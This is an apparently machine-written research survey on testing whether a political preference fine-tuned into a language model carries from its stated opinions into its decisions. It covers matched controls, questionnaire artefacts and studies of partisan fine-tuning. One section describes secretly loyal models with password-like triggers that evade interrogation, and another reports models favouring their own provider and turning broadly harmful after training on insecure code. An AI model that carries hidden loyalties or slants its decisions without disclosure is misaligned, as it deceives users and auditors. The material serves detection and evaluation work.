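# Measuring whether a preference trained into a language model carries from its stated opinions into its decisions

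## What is being measured: opinions, decisions and the step between them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies offer these models as assistants that answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks with other software. Developers adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can also make a model favour a political outlook, a company or a person. When someone does this on purpose, the result is called an implanted preference.

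A preference trained into a language model may show when a user asks for its opinion without changing what the model recommends, selects or does on the user's behalf. Researchers have studied these effects on decisions much less. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how four commercial models divide social budgets, reports that the fast-growing literature on the politics of language models had examined decisions about public money only indirectly.

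### The training and the comparison

Fine-tuning works on a model's weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces. Each training example pairs a question with a wanted answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the wanted answer becomes more probable. The model as it stood before this step is the base model. (Many researchers keep that term for a raw text predictor that nobody has yet turned into an assistant. Here it means only the starting point, which is often a finished assistant.)

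The example from here on is the free-market model, an assistant fine-tuned on 200 questions about economics and their answers. Each answer is written in dry academic prose that favours free markets, with support for lower taxes and less regulation and doubts about state intervention. The answers contain no slurs or conspiracy theories. The design follows *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), in which Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions.

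Comparing the free-market model with its base model can mislead, because fine-tuning on almost anything may change a model's tone, the length of its answers or its readiness to take a side. Graham and colleagues found that even the copies trained on balanced answers were to the right of the base model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both copies gave political answers that were very different from the base model's but usually similar to each other's. Someone who compared only the Southern copy with the base model could have attributed the change to the preference for Southern teams, even though training on coastal teams had a similar effect.

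The remedy is a matched control, a copy of the same base model that goes through the same training on balanced or oppositely slanted data. In the example, the control learns from the same 200 questions with even-handed answers. The difference between the two copies should then exclude the effects of what they share: the academic prose, the economic subject matter and the further training itself. A control trained on left-wing answers would make the difference larger and easier to detect, but that difference alone wouldn't show which copy had shifted.

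### Five outputs from one model

The slant could appear in anything the free-market model produces, but the easiest place to look is a questionnaire. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz that researchers often use, has 62 propositions, one of which is "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Researchers usually add an instruction to pick one, which makes the item a forced choice. If, to use invented figures, the free-market model agrees in 80% of runs and the control in 50%, the effect is 30 percentage points. A program can count the answers, but what they measure is less clear, because Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models' answers changed with how the prompt forced the choice and with trivial changes in wording.

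An essay is closer to ordinary use, since a user who asks what the model thinks of rent control may get four paragraphs back. Researchers can't tally agreement in an essay, so they use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to rate the text on a scale from left to right. Graham and colleagues warn that a judge may have political leanings of its own. Subtracting the control's score removes this bias if it adds the same amount to every score, but doesn't help if the judge detects one side's slant more readily than the other's. As a precaution, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had panels of three LLM judges compare pairs of texts and used the majority verdict. The judges were not told which condition produced each text, and they saw every pair in both orders.

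Suppose a council officer asks the model whether to put the town's bus routes out to private tender. She wants advice about buses, has no interest in the model's politics, and may act on the reply. The model's recommendation is an enacted decision, meaning a choice with consequences beyond the statement itself, while its questionnaire answer and essay are stated opinions. The effect of the training on this decision is the share of the free-market model's replies that recommend the tender, minus the same share for the control.

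Advice can also favor an option without recommending it, for instance through an estimate of how much the tender would save. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in commercial models that had been given no special training. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI. Detecting this required comparing replies to a counterfactual prompt pair, two prompts alike except for one detail that should not affect the correct answer.

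The free-market model could also work as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools such as file access instead of returning one reply. Suppose a foundation gives it 100 grant applications on housing and asks it to shortlist the best 20. The testers wrote the applications in pairs of equal quality, one proposing rent vouchers and the other public housing. The effect is the proportion of voucher projects on its shortlist minus the proportion on the control model's.

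The set-up is plausible because the funder La Caixa already uses language models to triage grant proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring proposals, and a proposal that the model and two reviewers all find weak gets no full review.

A model can produce a poor shortlist without being slanted, however. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared automated screening with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals, and the language model rejected more than half of the proposals the committee chose. The free-market model and its control would presumably both make such errors, so only the difference between their shortlists is relevant to measuring slant. Slanted selection does occur. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that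 models screening CVs could favour candidates who expressed trust in AI even when the qualifications matched.

The slant is hardest to see in code. Suppose a programmer asks for a program to hand out parking permits in a district with too few spaces, but doesn't specify a rule for who gets them. The model has to supply one, such as a waiting list, a lottery or an auction. The rule may be a single line that the programmer never reads. Testers can count how often each copy of the model writes an auction.

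Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, scored a real default in much this way. They took the rate at which a model's code used services from its own provider's ecosystem and subtracted the rate at which unaffiliated models chose those services for the same tasks. Models favored their own providers more in agentic work than in direct answers. However, because the controls were other companies' models rather than matched copies of the same model, the difference also includes the effects of anything else that sets those models apart.

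The arithmetic is the same for all five outputs. Let S be the average score of an output, on a scale where higher means more favourable to free markets. Then

effect = S(free-market model) − S(matched control)

A judge's rating of essays and a share of grant applications on a shortlist have no common unit, so a large number for the first and a small number for the second don't show that the slant is weaker in the model's decisions than in its stated opinions.

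Transfer is a change in enacted decisions caused by the same training that changed stated opinions. For the free-market model, this means that training on the same 200 answers changed both its opinions, in the questionnaire or the essay, and its decisions, in the bus advice, the shortlist or the permit program. Comparison with the matched control justifies the word "caused". The definition does not require the changed opinion to cause the changed decision, since the training could have produced each separately.

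A finding of no difference needs to be interpreted as carefully as a difference. If 20 of the applications are plainly better than the rest, no preference could change the shortlist. Testers can check for this with a positive control, a manipulation known to have an effect. They might first confirm, on applications of near-equal merit, that openly instructing the control model to prefer voucher projects changes its choices. If the same instruction then leaves the real shortlist unchanged, the test could not have detected an implanted preference either.

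### Topics, formats and decisions

The claim that a trained slant "generalises" can mean three things. It can mean that the slant reaches new topics. Researchers test this with held-out topics, which are subjects, such as policing, that they exclude entirely from the training data and use only for testing. A model's topic breadth is the range of held-out topics on which its answers differ from the base model's. Because the comparison is with the base model, researchers must put a matched control through the same test before attributing the breadth to the slant. The claim can also mean that the slant survives new wordings and formats, such as when "What is your opinion on" becomes "What is your view on", or when an open question replaces the four listed answers. Finally, it can mean that the slant reaches decisions.

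A trained slant can easily spread to new topics and survive rewording without changing any decisions. Suppose the training has given the free-market model something like the voice of a conservative economist. Its essays on policing and climate lean to the right of the control's, however the tester phrases the request. But when it scores the grant applications line by line using the foundation's scoring sheet, it produces the same shortlist as the control.

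Or suppose the model has learned a narrower habit of using prices whenever there is something to allocate. Its answers on policing would match the control's, but it would still write auctions into the permit program and rank vouchers above public housing. A tester who checked only how many topics the preference affected would miss this habit.

A trained preference can also carry across topics but not across question formats. Under forced choice, the free-market model might take the right-wing option on both markets and policing, but set out both sides of either subject when the question is open, as the control does. A model might also decline to give political opinions however the question is worded, while still biasing the shortlist. This isn't transfer as defined here, because no stated opinion changed, but it is arguably the case that should worry a user most.

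Some evidence supports treating opinions and decisions separately. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) had models classify texts in sensitive tasks while playing political roles. The roles affected the models' performance differently from topic to topic, and the results did not establish a simple mapping from a position on the political compass to harm in use. The roles came from prompts rather than training, so the finding is only suggestive for the free-market model.

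### Undisclosed loyalties

A preference for free markets is fairly mild in an assistant, but the same measurements matter more if the training favours a government, a company or an executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The lack of disclosure makes the problem technical. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty written into a developer's published specification, but they can't easily respond to one that nobody outside knows about.

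Installing a secret loyalty in a language model would take access to its training. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points to senior executives and technical leads at AI companies, who have that access directly, and to states with insiders in those companies. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists company employees as possible attackers, along with foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems.

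The best-known public case is ambiguous. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 model turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al.), xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins.

The agenda classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first, activation breadth, ranges from a loyalty that switches on only at a narrow trigger, such as a password, to one where the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal. The second, action space breadth, ranges from one pre-specified action, such as inserting a particular vulnerability into code, to whatever action the model judges most useful to the principal.

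Each dimension can make a loyalty harder to detect. If the trigger is narrow, such as a password, a tester can ask any number of ordinary questions without setting it off. If the action space is wide, no fixed list of outputs to check is long enough. A tester might check the model's shortlists and code, for example, when the loyalty affects only its advice. Asking the model directly may not help either. The agenda reports that Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into openly available models, and that direct interrogation never uncovered one, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of what they were looking for. According to the agenda, adequate tests of behaviour need scenarios in which a possible principal's interests are at stake, with matched controls.

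Researchers disagree about how much a model's stated opinions can contribute to such a test. Graham and colleagues argue that narrow training can give a model a general outlook that affects its answers on subjects the training didn't cover. Röttger and colleagues argue that questionnaire answers depend so heavily on the wording and the forced format that they support only local claims about a model's values. Zhou and Ackerman argue that a model can rank outcomes coherently when asked and still perform no better when working towards the outcomes it ranks highest. Betley and colleagues argue that a model's values shape both its answers and its actions, mostly without disclosure to the user.

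## The view that narrow training installs a general outlook

According to this view, the free-market model's 200 answers on economics teach it the general outlook of the sort of person who would write them, and this outlook affects what it writes about prisons, medicine and holidays. A tester who accepts the view should expect transfer by default. A person with a general outlook applies it when drawing up a grant shortlist as well as when writing an essay, and a model that imitates such a person presumably would too.

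### The inferred speaker

A language model first learns to continue text written by a vast number of authors, whose opinions tend to cluster. Someone who argues for lower taxes on capital in one paragraph is probably more likely than average to call for longer prison sentences in the next, so a model that picks up on who is writing will predict the second paragraph better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters at this stage, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account of the same idea, describes the user as talking to this character rather than to the AI itself.

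Fine-tuning could make 200 free-market answers more probable by separately adjusting how the model treats tariffs, minimum wages and every other subject in the set. It could also turn the Assistant character into a free-market economist, a single change that would make all 200 answers more probable at once. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Graham and colleagues cite, found in related experiments that models learn the broad change more easily. Because free-market economists in the model's original training text also have opinions about prisons, the slant appears even on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

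"Inferring a speaker" is a loose description. The explanation requires only that the model's weights already group opinions by the kind of person who holds them, not that the model reasons about who wrote the answers.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes that the replies didn't mention. On a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the trained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time and the original never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code, for instance for teaching, which changed the assistant's apparent intent. However, harmful answers became more frequent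 when the questions asked for a reply formatted like code, so the new character didn't appear equally in all contexts.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation of the insecure-code result, in which fine-tuning erodes the internal structures that keep a model aligned. Erosion could explain why a model gets worse in general, but it less easily explains why training on left-leaning answers moves a model in the opposite direction from training on right-leaning answers to the same questions.

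### An earlier experiment with partisan answers

Researchers had already seen a political slant spread from one topic to others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, on 1,000 answers about a single topic, after removing questions that also touched on any of the other five. GPT-4 labelled the trained models' replies as left, neutral or right. A model's score, which could range from −1 to 1, was the share of right-leaning replies minus the share of left-leaning ones.

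The slant spread to most of the other topics. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race, and some shifts were close to 2, the maximum. A hundred examples about gender were enough to move Llama-2-7B on the economy and race, although a hundred right-leaning ones barely moved it on immigration.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the models had only picked up partisan turns of phrase that GPT-4 then recognised. They gave the trained models the Political Compass Test, scored with the test's own algorithm, and also tried a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. The shifts persisted. I think prompting for partisanship would be a more serious problem in any such design, and the template that Chen and colleagues list for generating responses calls for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". Some of the measured shift may therefore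 be in which side a model takes when told to take one.

### Dry answers about economics

Graham and colleagues replaced openly partisan answers with ones that would pass a content filter and that an economist could defend. One question was what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer focuses on the efficiency costs of taxing capital, the left-leaning one focuses on the fact that the richest receive most capital income, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness and ease of collection. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers and, separately, on sets of 50 to 150 examples about musical taste, food safety, workplace policy, business finance and diet supplements.

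To measure the effect, they put questions on other subjects to each trained copy and to the base model. An LLM judge, also GPT-4.1, placed every reply on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p and a subject area k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, trained model) − s̄ₖ(p, base model)

where s̄ₖ is the judge's mean score over repeated replies to the same prompt. A negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues averaged the shifts within each category of questions and counted a category towards the model's breadth if the average differed significantly from zero.

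The copy trained on right-leaning economics shifted by an average of −0.19 across ten categories, which included criminal justice, medicine, history before 1900 and cultural taste. The left-leaning copy shifted by an average of +0.17. Both copies shifted significantly in all ten categories. The right-leaning copy moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Scores also shifted in eight everyday categories, such as holiday planning and food. The negative control was 46 questions on hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, where a political slant should make no difference. Scores there barely changed, which suggests that the judge wasn't just reacting to any fine-tuned model.

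The training data didn't have to be about policy. Training on 62 practical questions about subjects such as pricing and revenue forecasts shifted the model by −0.14 when the answers leaned right and by +0.13 when they leaned left. Fifty answers in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant shifted it by +0.15. These effects are 73% to 90% as large as those of the original economics sets. A company could plausibly assemble such data without any political purpose.

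Graham and colleagues asked eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and had a judge mark each reply as extreme or not. The right-leaning economics copy gave extreme replies 28% of the time, while the base model and the balanced copy never did. But the rate fell to 2% when the same right-leaning content appeared in the friendly tone of a chat assistant. The inferred-speaker explanation fits this drop fairly well, since a chatty assistant and a dry academic are different speakers even when they hold the same economic views.

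It also fits the results for music. A copy trained to discuss classical music like a snobbish professor moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (+0.08). In their slides on the work, Graham and colleagues describe the models as adopting specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, and say they don't know the mechanism. This makes testing harder, because a persona with mixed views can have an average left-right score near zero.

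### Amplification

Few-shot prompting can make a model imitate a speaker with less computation than fine-tuning, because it puts a few examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the base model five question-and-answer pairs from the training set, told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, and asked it the same test questions. They define amplification as the difference between the fine-tuned model's shift and the prompted model's shift.

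On economics questions outside the training set, prompting with the right-leaning examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did (−0.21 compared with −0.26). On other subjects, the result depended on the examples' political direction. Averaged over the ten categories, the left-leaning examples shifted the prompted model by +0.15, compared with +0.21 for fine-tuning, while the right-leaning examples shifted it by only −0.01, compared with −0.21. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model slightly to the left.

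Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting shows the direction of the change and fine-tuning pushes it further. This describes the left-leaning copy better than the right-leaning one, whose shift outside economics was almost all amplification. If five answers are enough to reveal a free-market economist, it's a little odd that the prompted model adopted his views only on economics. Perhaps the base model's leftward lean and its safety training kept it from adopting the rest. The fine-tuned copy also learned from 200 examples, while the prompted model saw five, so amplification can't by itself show that fine-tuning does something different in kind.

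### Subtracting the balanced copy

All of these shifts are relative to the base model, and the balanced copy also moved right. The table compares the three economics copies. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google. In every row, a higher number means further left. The first row averages the category figures from a repeat run, so it differs slightly from the headline results.

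| Test | Base model | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, open answers (mean shift) | 0 | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4.1, forced choice (left-wing options picked) | not reported | 23% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, OpinionsQA (closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans) | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-3, open answers (mean shift) | 0 | −0.04 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
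| Gemma-3, forced choice (left-wing options picked) | 39% | 21% | 46% | 32% |

Measured against the balanced copy, the rightward effect on GPT-4.1's open answers shrinks from −0.20 to −0.15, and the leftward effect grows from +0.19 to about +0.25. Both effects remain, but about a quarter of the apparent effect of right-leaning answers came from training on academic economics of any kind. Tone also seems to matter, since balanced answers in the chat-assistant style moved the model by only about −0.02.

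Gemma-3's results are harder to reconcile with this view. In open answers, its balanced copy ended up further right than the copy trained on right-leaning answers, so these answers give no sign that the right-leaning content moved the model right. The forced-choice test does show an effect, with the right-leaning copy 11 percentage points below the control. Forced-choice questions have their own problems, but they rule out a judge's bias as the explanation.

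The balanced copy, which served as the control, also became more extreme on 85 prompts about race science, antisemitism and similar subjects, many of them leading. It and the right-leaning copy both scored 0.28 for extremity, against 0.09 for the base model. In a repeat run, the balanced copy changed less than the right-leaning copy, but still more than half as much. The right-leaning copy had also become more extreme on prompts designed to elicit far-left views. Weakened safety training could account for both results, and seems to explain them at least as well as the idea that training produced a right-wing speaker. It doesn't explain the results on neutral questions, where the balanced copy gave no extreme replies.

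OpinionsQA, an external benchmark, lets researchers compare a model's answers to 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1 from a mild Democratic lean to roughly the midpoint, a smaller change than "right-wing outlook" suggests. The effect also varied by topic. The left-leaning and right-leaning copies differed sharply on gun policy in the 2020 survey (+0.21 and −0.03) but hardly at all on race in America (0.00 and +0.01). The small difference on race may only mean that few of those questions divide the parties, but it still seems at odds with the right-leaning copy's extreme replies to open questions about racial groups.

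The slant weakened when Graham and colleagues added 200 neutral examples, on subjects such as programming, to the 200 economics ones. The left-leaning copy kept about half its shift and still differed from the base model in all ten categories, while the right-leaning copy kept a mean shift of only −0.02 and differed in two. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning training lost more of its effect because it had to work against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left.

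Chen and colleagues had found a more persistent effect. A thousand partisan answers still shifted Llama-2-7B substantially when mixed with about 50,000 general ones. Their answers were openly political, though, and there were five times as many of them. Applying either result to a commercial assistant would be risky, because its developer trains it on far more varied material.

### Word association and the choice of topics

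Some of the breadth may come from associations between words rather than from a general outlook. Graham and colleagues asked their political models 160 questions about physical direction, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The base model picked "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the right-leaning economics copy and 36% for the left-leaning copy. The right-leaning copy also chose starboard over port and clockwise over anticlockwise more often than the base model did, but its choices between east and west didn't change.

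Conservative economic views give a speaker no reason to prefer stirring tea clockwise, so the inferred speaker explains this result poorly. A simpler explanation is that training strengthened everything the model associates with the word "right", which doesn't include east or west. Graham and colleagues themselves suggest that the effect may be shallow. Word association seems unlikely to produce a whole argument about sentencing policy, but it could influence a forced choice between two short options, which is where the Gemma-3 results look strongest.

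Another problem is that Graham and colleagues picked the categories by hand, and they acknowledge that they could detect only shifts they had thought to look for. A result of ten out of ten therefore doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour has changed. The list may omit subjects where nothing moved, or others where the model changed in ways a left-right scale doesn't capture.

The food-safety experiment shows how much the choice of scale matters. The judge rated replies on a scale from rigorously scientific to credulous. Training on accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine made replies more credulous on every subject tested, including the 46 hobby questions used as a negative control, where the score rose by 0.27. Training on the same advice in a scientific tone lowered the hobby score by 0.27. These changes suggest that the judge was partly scoring tone. The political scale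 passed this check, but the food-safety result is a reason to run the check every time.

### Sports teams

Terry's sports-team experiment also tests the explanation that the model infers who is speaking, since the training data contain almost nothing except a clue to the speaker's identity. Each of the roughly 100 examples asks for a favourite sports team and answers with a team's name. If the explanation is right, the Southern copy should become conservative and the coastal copy liberal, as Terry expected.

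Terry chose nine political questions in advance and asked the base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and both trained copies to answer each on a scale from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the base model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number. The trained copies spread their probability more widely and sometimes centred it elsewhere on the scale. Both copies supported gun rights more than the base model did, but both supported abortion too, and neither had a clear partisan lean.

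When Terry asked the copies to explain their most unusual ratings, the replies were often confused. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes defended the number, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions, whereas the base model would normally deny having any, or that it may have made them less coherent.

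Graham and colleagues cite this as a case of narrow training that shifts political beliefs. It is, but the shift isn't what the inferred-speaker explanation predicted. A defender could reply that a team name gives very little evidence about a speaker, and that the music data, with their complaints about filthy lyrics, give much more. That seems reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because someone would have to specify beforehand how much evidence about a speaker is enough. Terry's hypothesis at least made a definite prediction, though that prediction turned out to be wrong.

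### Opinions without actions

Graham and colleagues report no test, in the main text or the appendices, in which a trained model used a tool or carried out a task for someone. Their closest test used 40 prompts from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, where the model's reply amounts to advice. The base model scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that the model fully pushes back. Training on accurate food advice lowered the score to 0.58 when the advice was written in a wellness tone and raised it to 0.82 when the same advice was written in a scientific tone.

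Among the political models, the copy trained on right-leaning business finance fell to 0.51, while its balanced control was at 0.67. This difference between matched copies shows that slanted training can affect what a model advises. But agreeing with someone who wants to skip chemotherapy isn't a free-market recommendation, so the result doesn't show that the preference itself carried over.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* addresses the question more directly. Its experiments trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, then tested them on political questions, broader questions about their worldview, and a separate task that measures gender bias. The shift shrank as the questions moved further from the training material, but the training still affected results on the bias task. By contrast, training on invented documents about subjects such as factory farming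 changed how models wrote about those subjects but not what they did on downstream tasks. If training had installed a general outlook, the shift should not have shrunk so readily with distance, but the effect on the bias task is what defenders of that view would expect. The results also suggest that a tester can't use the spread of a slant across topics to infer the size of its effect on decisions.

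## The view that questionnaire answers are made by the questionnaire

Some of the evidence for a general outlook came from questionnaires, including the forced-choice gap between the slanted and balanced copies of Gemma-3. Sceptics argue that such answers depend heavily on how the researcher words the question, lists the options and demands a reply. If they are right, finding that the free-market model agrees with "the freer the market, the freer the people" in 80% of runs shows a tester how it responds to one prompt, but little about its essays or grant shortlists.

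Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from models that nobody deliberately trained to hold a particular preference. This makes it fairly easy to interpret, because when only the prompt changes, training can't explain a change in the answers.

### How the Political Compass Test turns answers into a score

The test's propositions cover the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex, and the respondent's view of their country and the world. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two scales from −10 to 10, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. The weights are secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered them almost exactly by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website and fitting a linear model to the scores.

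Only 18 of the 62 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. The remaining one, on whether a genuine free market requires restrictions on monopoly-building multinationals, affects neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, so a few answers can change the score substantially. If a model answered at random, its economic scores would have a standard deviation of about two points.

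### Forcing an answer, rewording the question and allowing free text

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. In January 2024, the researchers tried the test on ten models without such prompts. Three of the four GPT models and Zephyr, an open model built on Mistral 7B, never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. A version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate of valid answers, picking an option for 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 95% included a disclaimer about the model's inability to hold opinions and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

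Röttger and colleagues then tried four ways of forcing an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the researcher would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but mostly stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is poor evidence of a view it already held.

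The wording of the question also changed the answers. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening line and tested them on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that complied most. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" each proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Changing two or three economic answers from one extreme to the other is enough to produce a shift of that size. For both models, the largest differences between wordings exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. For 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another, and Mistral did so for 14. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

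Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 classified the results, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed with them when writing. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

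This one-sidedness suggests that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement. Röttger and colleagues report that the changed answers were mostly more right-wing and more libertarian. But if the models had only lost a habit of agreeing, the direction of the change would depend on how the test's propositions are slanted. In an earlier study that they review, GPT-3.5 also looked much more centrist after researchers negated the propositions, which a habit of agreeing would produce.

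### The letter A

Models also favour particular answer labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to ask people about matters such as their sex, income and health insurance. Instead of waiting for a written reply, the researchers looked at the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They repeated every question with the answers in different orders, and defined a model's A-bias on a question with k answers as

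A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

where P("A") is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model that responded only to the content of the answers would score zero.

All the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A". It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in models trained to follow instructions as in raw text predictors. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the label "A" to other positions in the list. With the usual order of the two answers to the question about sex, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too few women, and reversing the order could make it seem to represent one with far too many.

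When the researchers averaged over the answer orders, the raw text predictors gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but generally weren't closer to those of real Americans. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

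The census questions are an odd test of opinion, since a model has no sex or health insurance and an even split is a reasonable answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related problem in opinion surveys, where a model whose answers are close to random will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Earlier research had found that raw models resembled moderates and people on lower incomes, the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. A shift towards the partisan midpoint, such as the one Graham and colleagues measured with OpinionsQA, could therefore come from either noisier or more conservative answers.

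A model's preference for an answer label can look like an opinion. Suppose a model picks "A" in 70% of runs, whichever answer it labels. A researcher asks whether freer markets make people freer, with "agree" as A and "disagree" as B. The model agrees 70% of the time and looks like a supporter of free markets. With the options swapped, it agrees 30% of the time and looks like an opponent. Averaging the two orders gives 50% agreement, which is no leaning either way, and the bias toward A is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

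Balancing the order removes the false leaning, but the resulting 50% could also come from a model with a real, evenly balanced view. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns about this in the Political Compass Test, where random answers and answers that favour one label both average out to the exact centre of the chart. A small model that lands there may have no consistent answers. Balancing the order also doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list.

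### Newer models

Models have changed a lot since those experiments, and several studies from 2026 found steadier answers. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models three political questionnaires, each under ten prompt wordings derived from those of Röttger and colleagues. On the Political Compass economic scale, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variation in scores and differences between wordings for about 0.5%. The figures for the other scales listed in the paper were similar, and wording never accounted for more than 2%.

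This result only partly answers the sceptics, because a share of variation depends on what else varies. If the seven models are far apart, a change of wording can move each one noticeably and still account for little of the total. A stable score also may not reflect political views, since a model that always leans towards "agree" would get much the same result every time. Sakhawat and colleagues also found a problem with what the Political Compass measures. Across models, its social scale, which is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, barely correlated with another questionnaire's measure of attitudes to authority (0.03) but correlated strongly with that questionnaire's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). The economic scales of the three questionnaires agreed closely, so this problem is less of a concern when testing the free-market model.

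*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied more of the set-up and found larger effects. It tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format, option order and other features, and reports that instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores. Letting a model reason in writing before choosing an option also changed the result systematically. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since this one varied many features across two model families, while the other varied only the opening of the prompt across a diverse set of models.

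The type of question also matters. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same Claude configuration on the same day gave scores with opposite signs in fewer than 1% of cases. Scores differed slightly more between consecutive days than within a day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to a daily reshuffle of the list. The instructions never changed, so the results are evidence of stability over time but little evidence of how rewording affects the scores.

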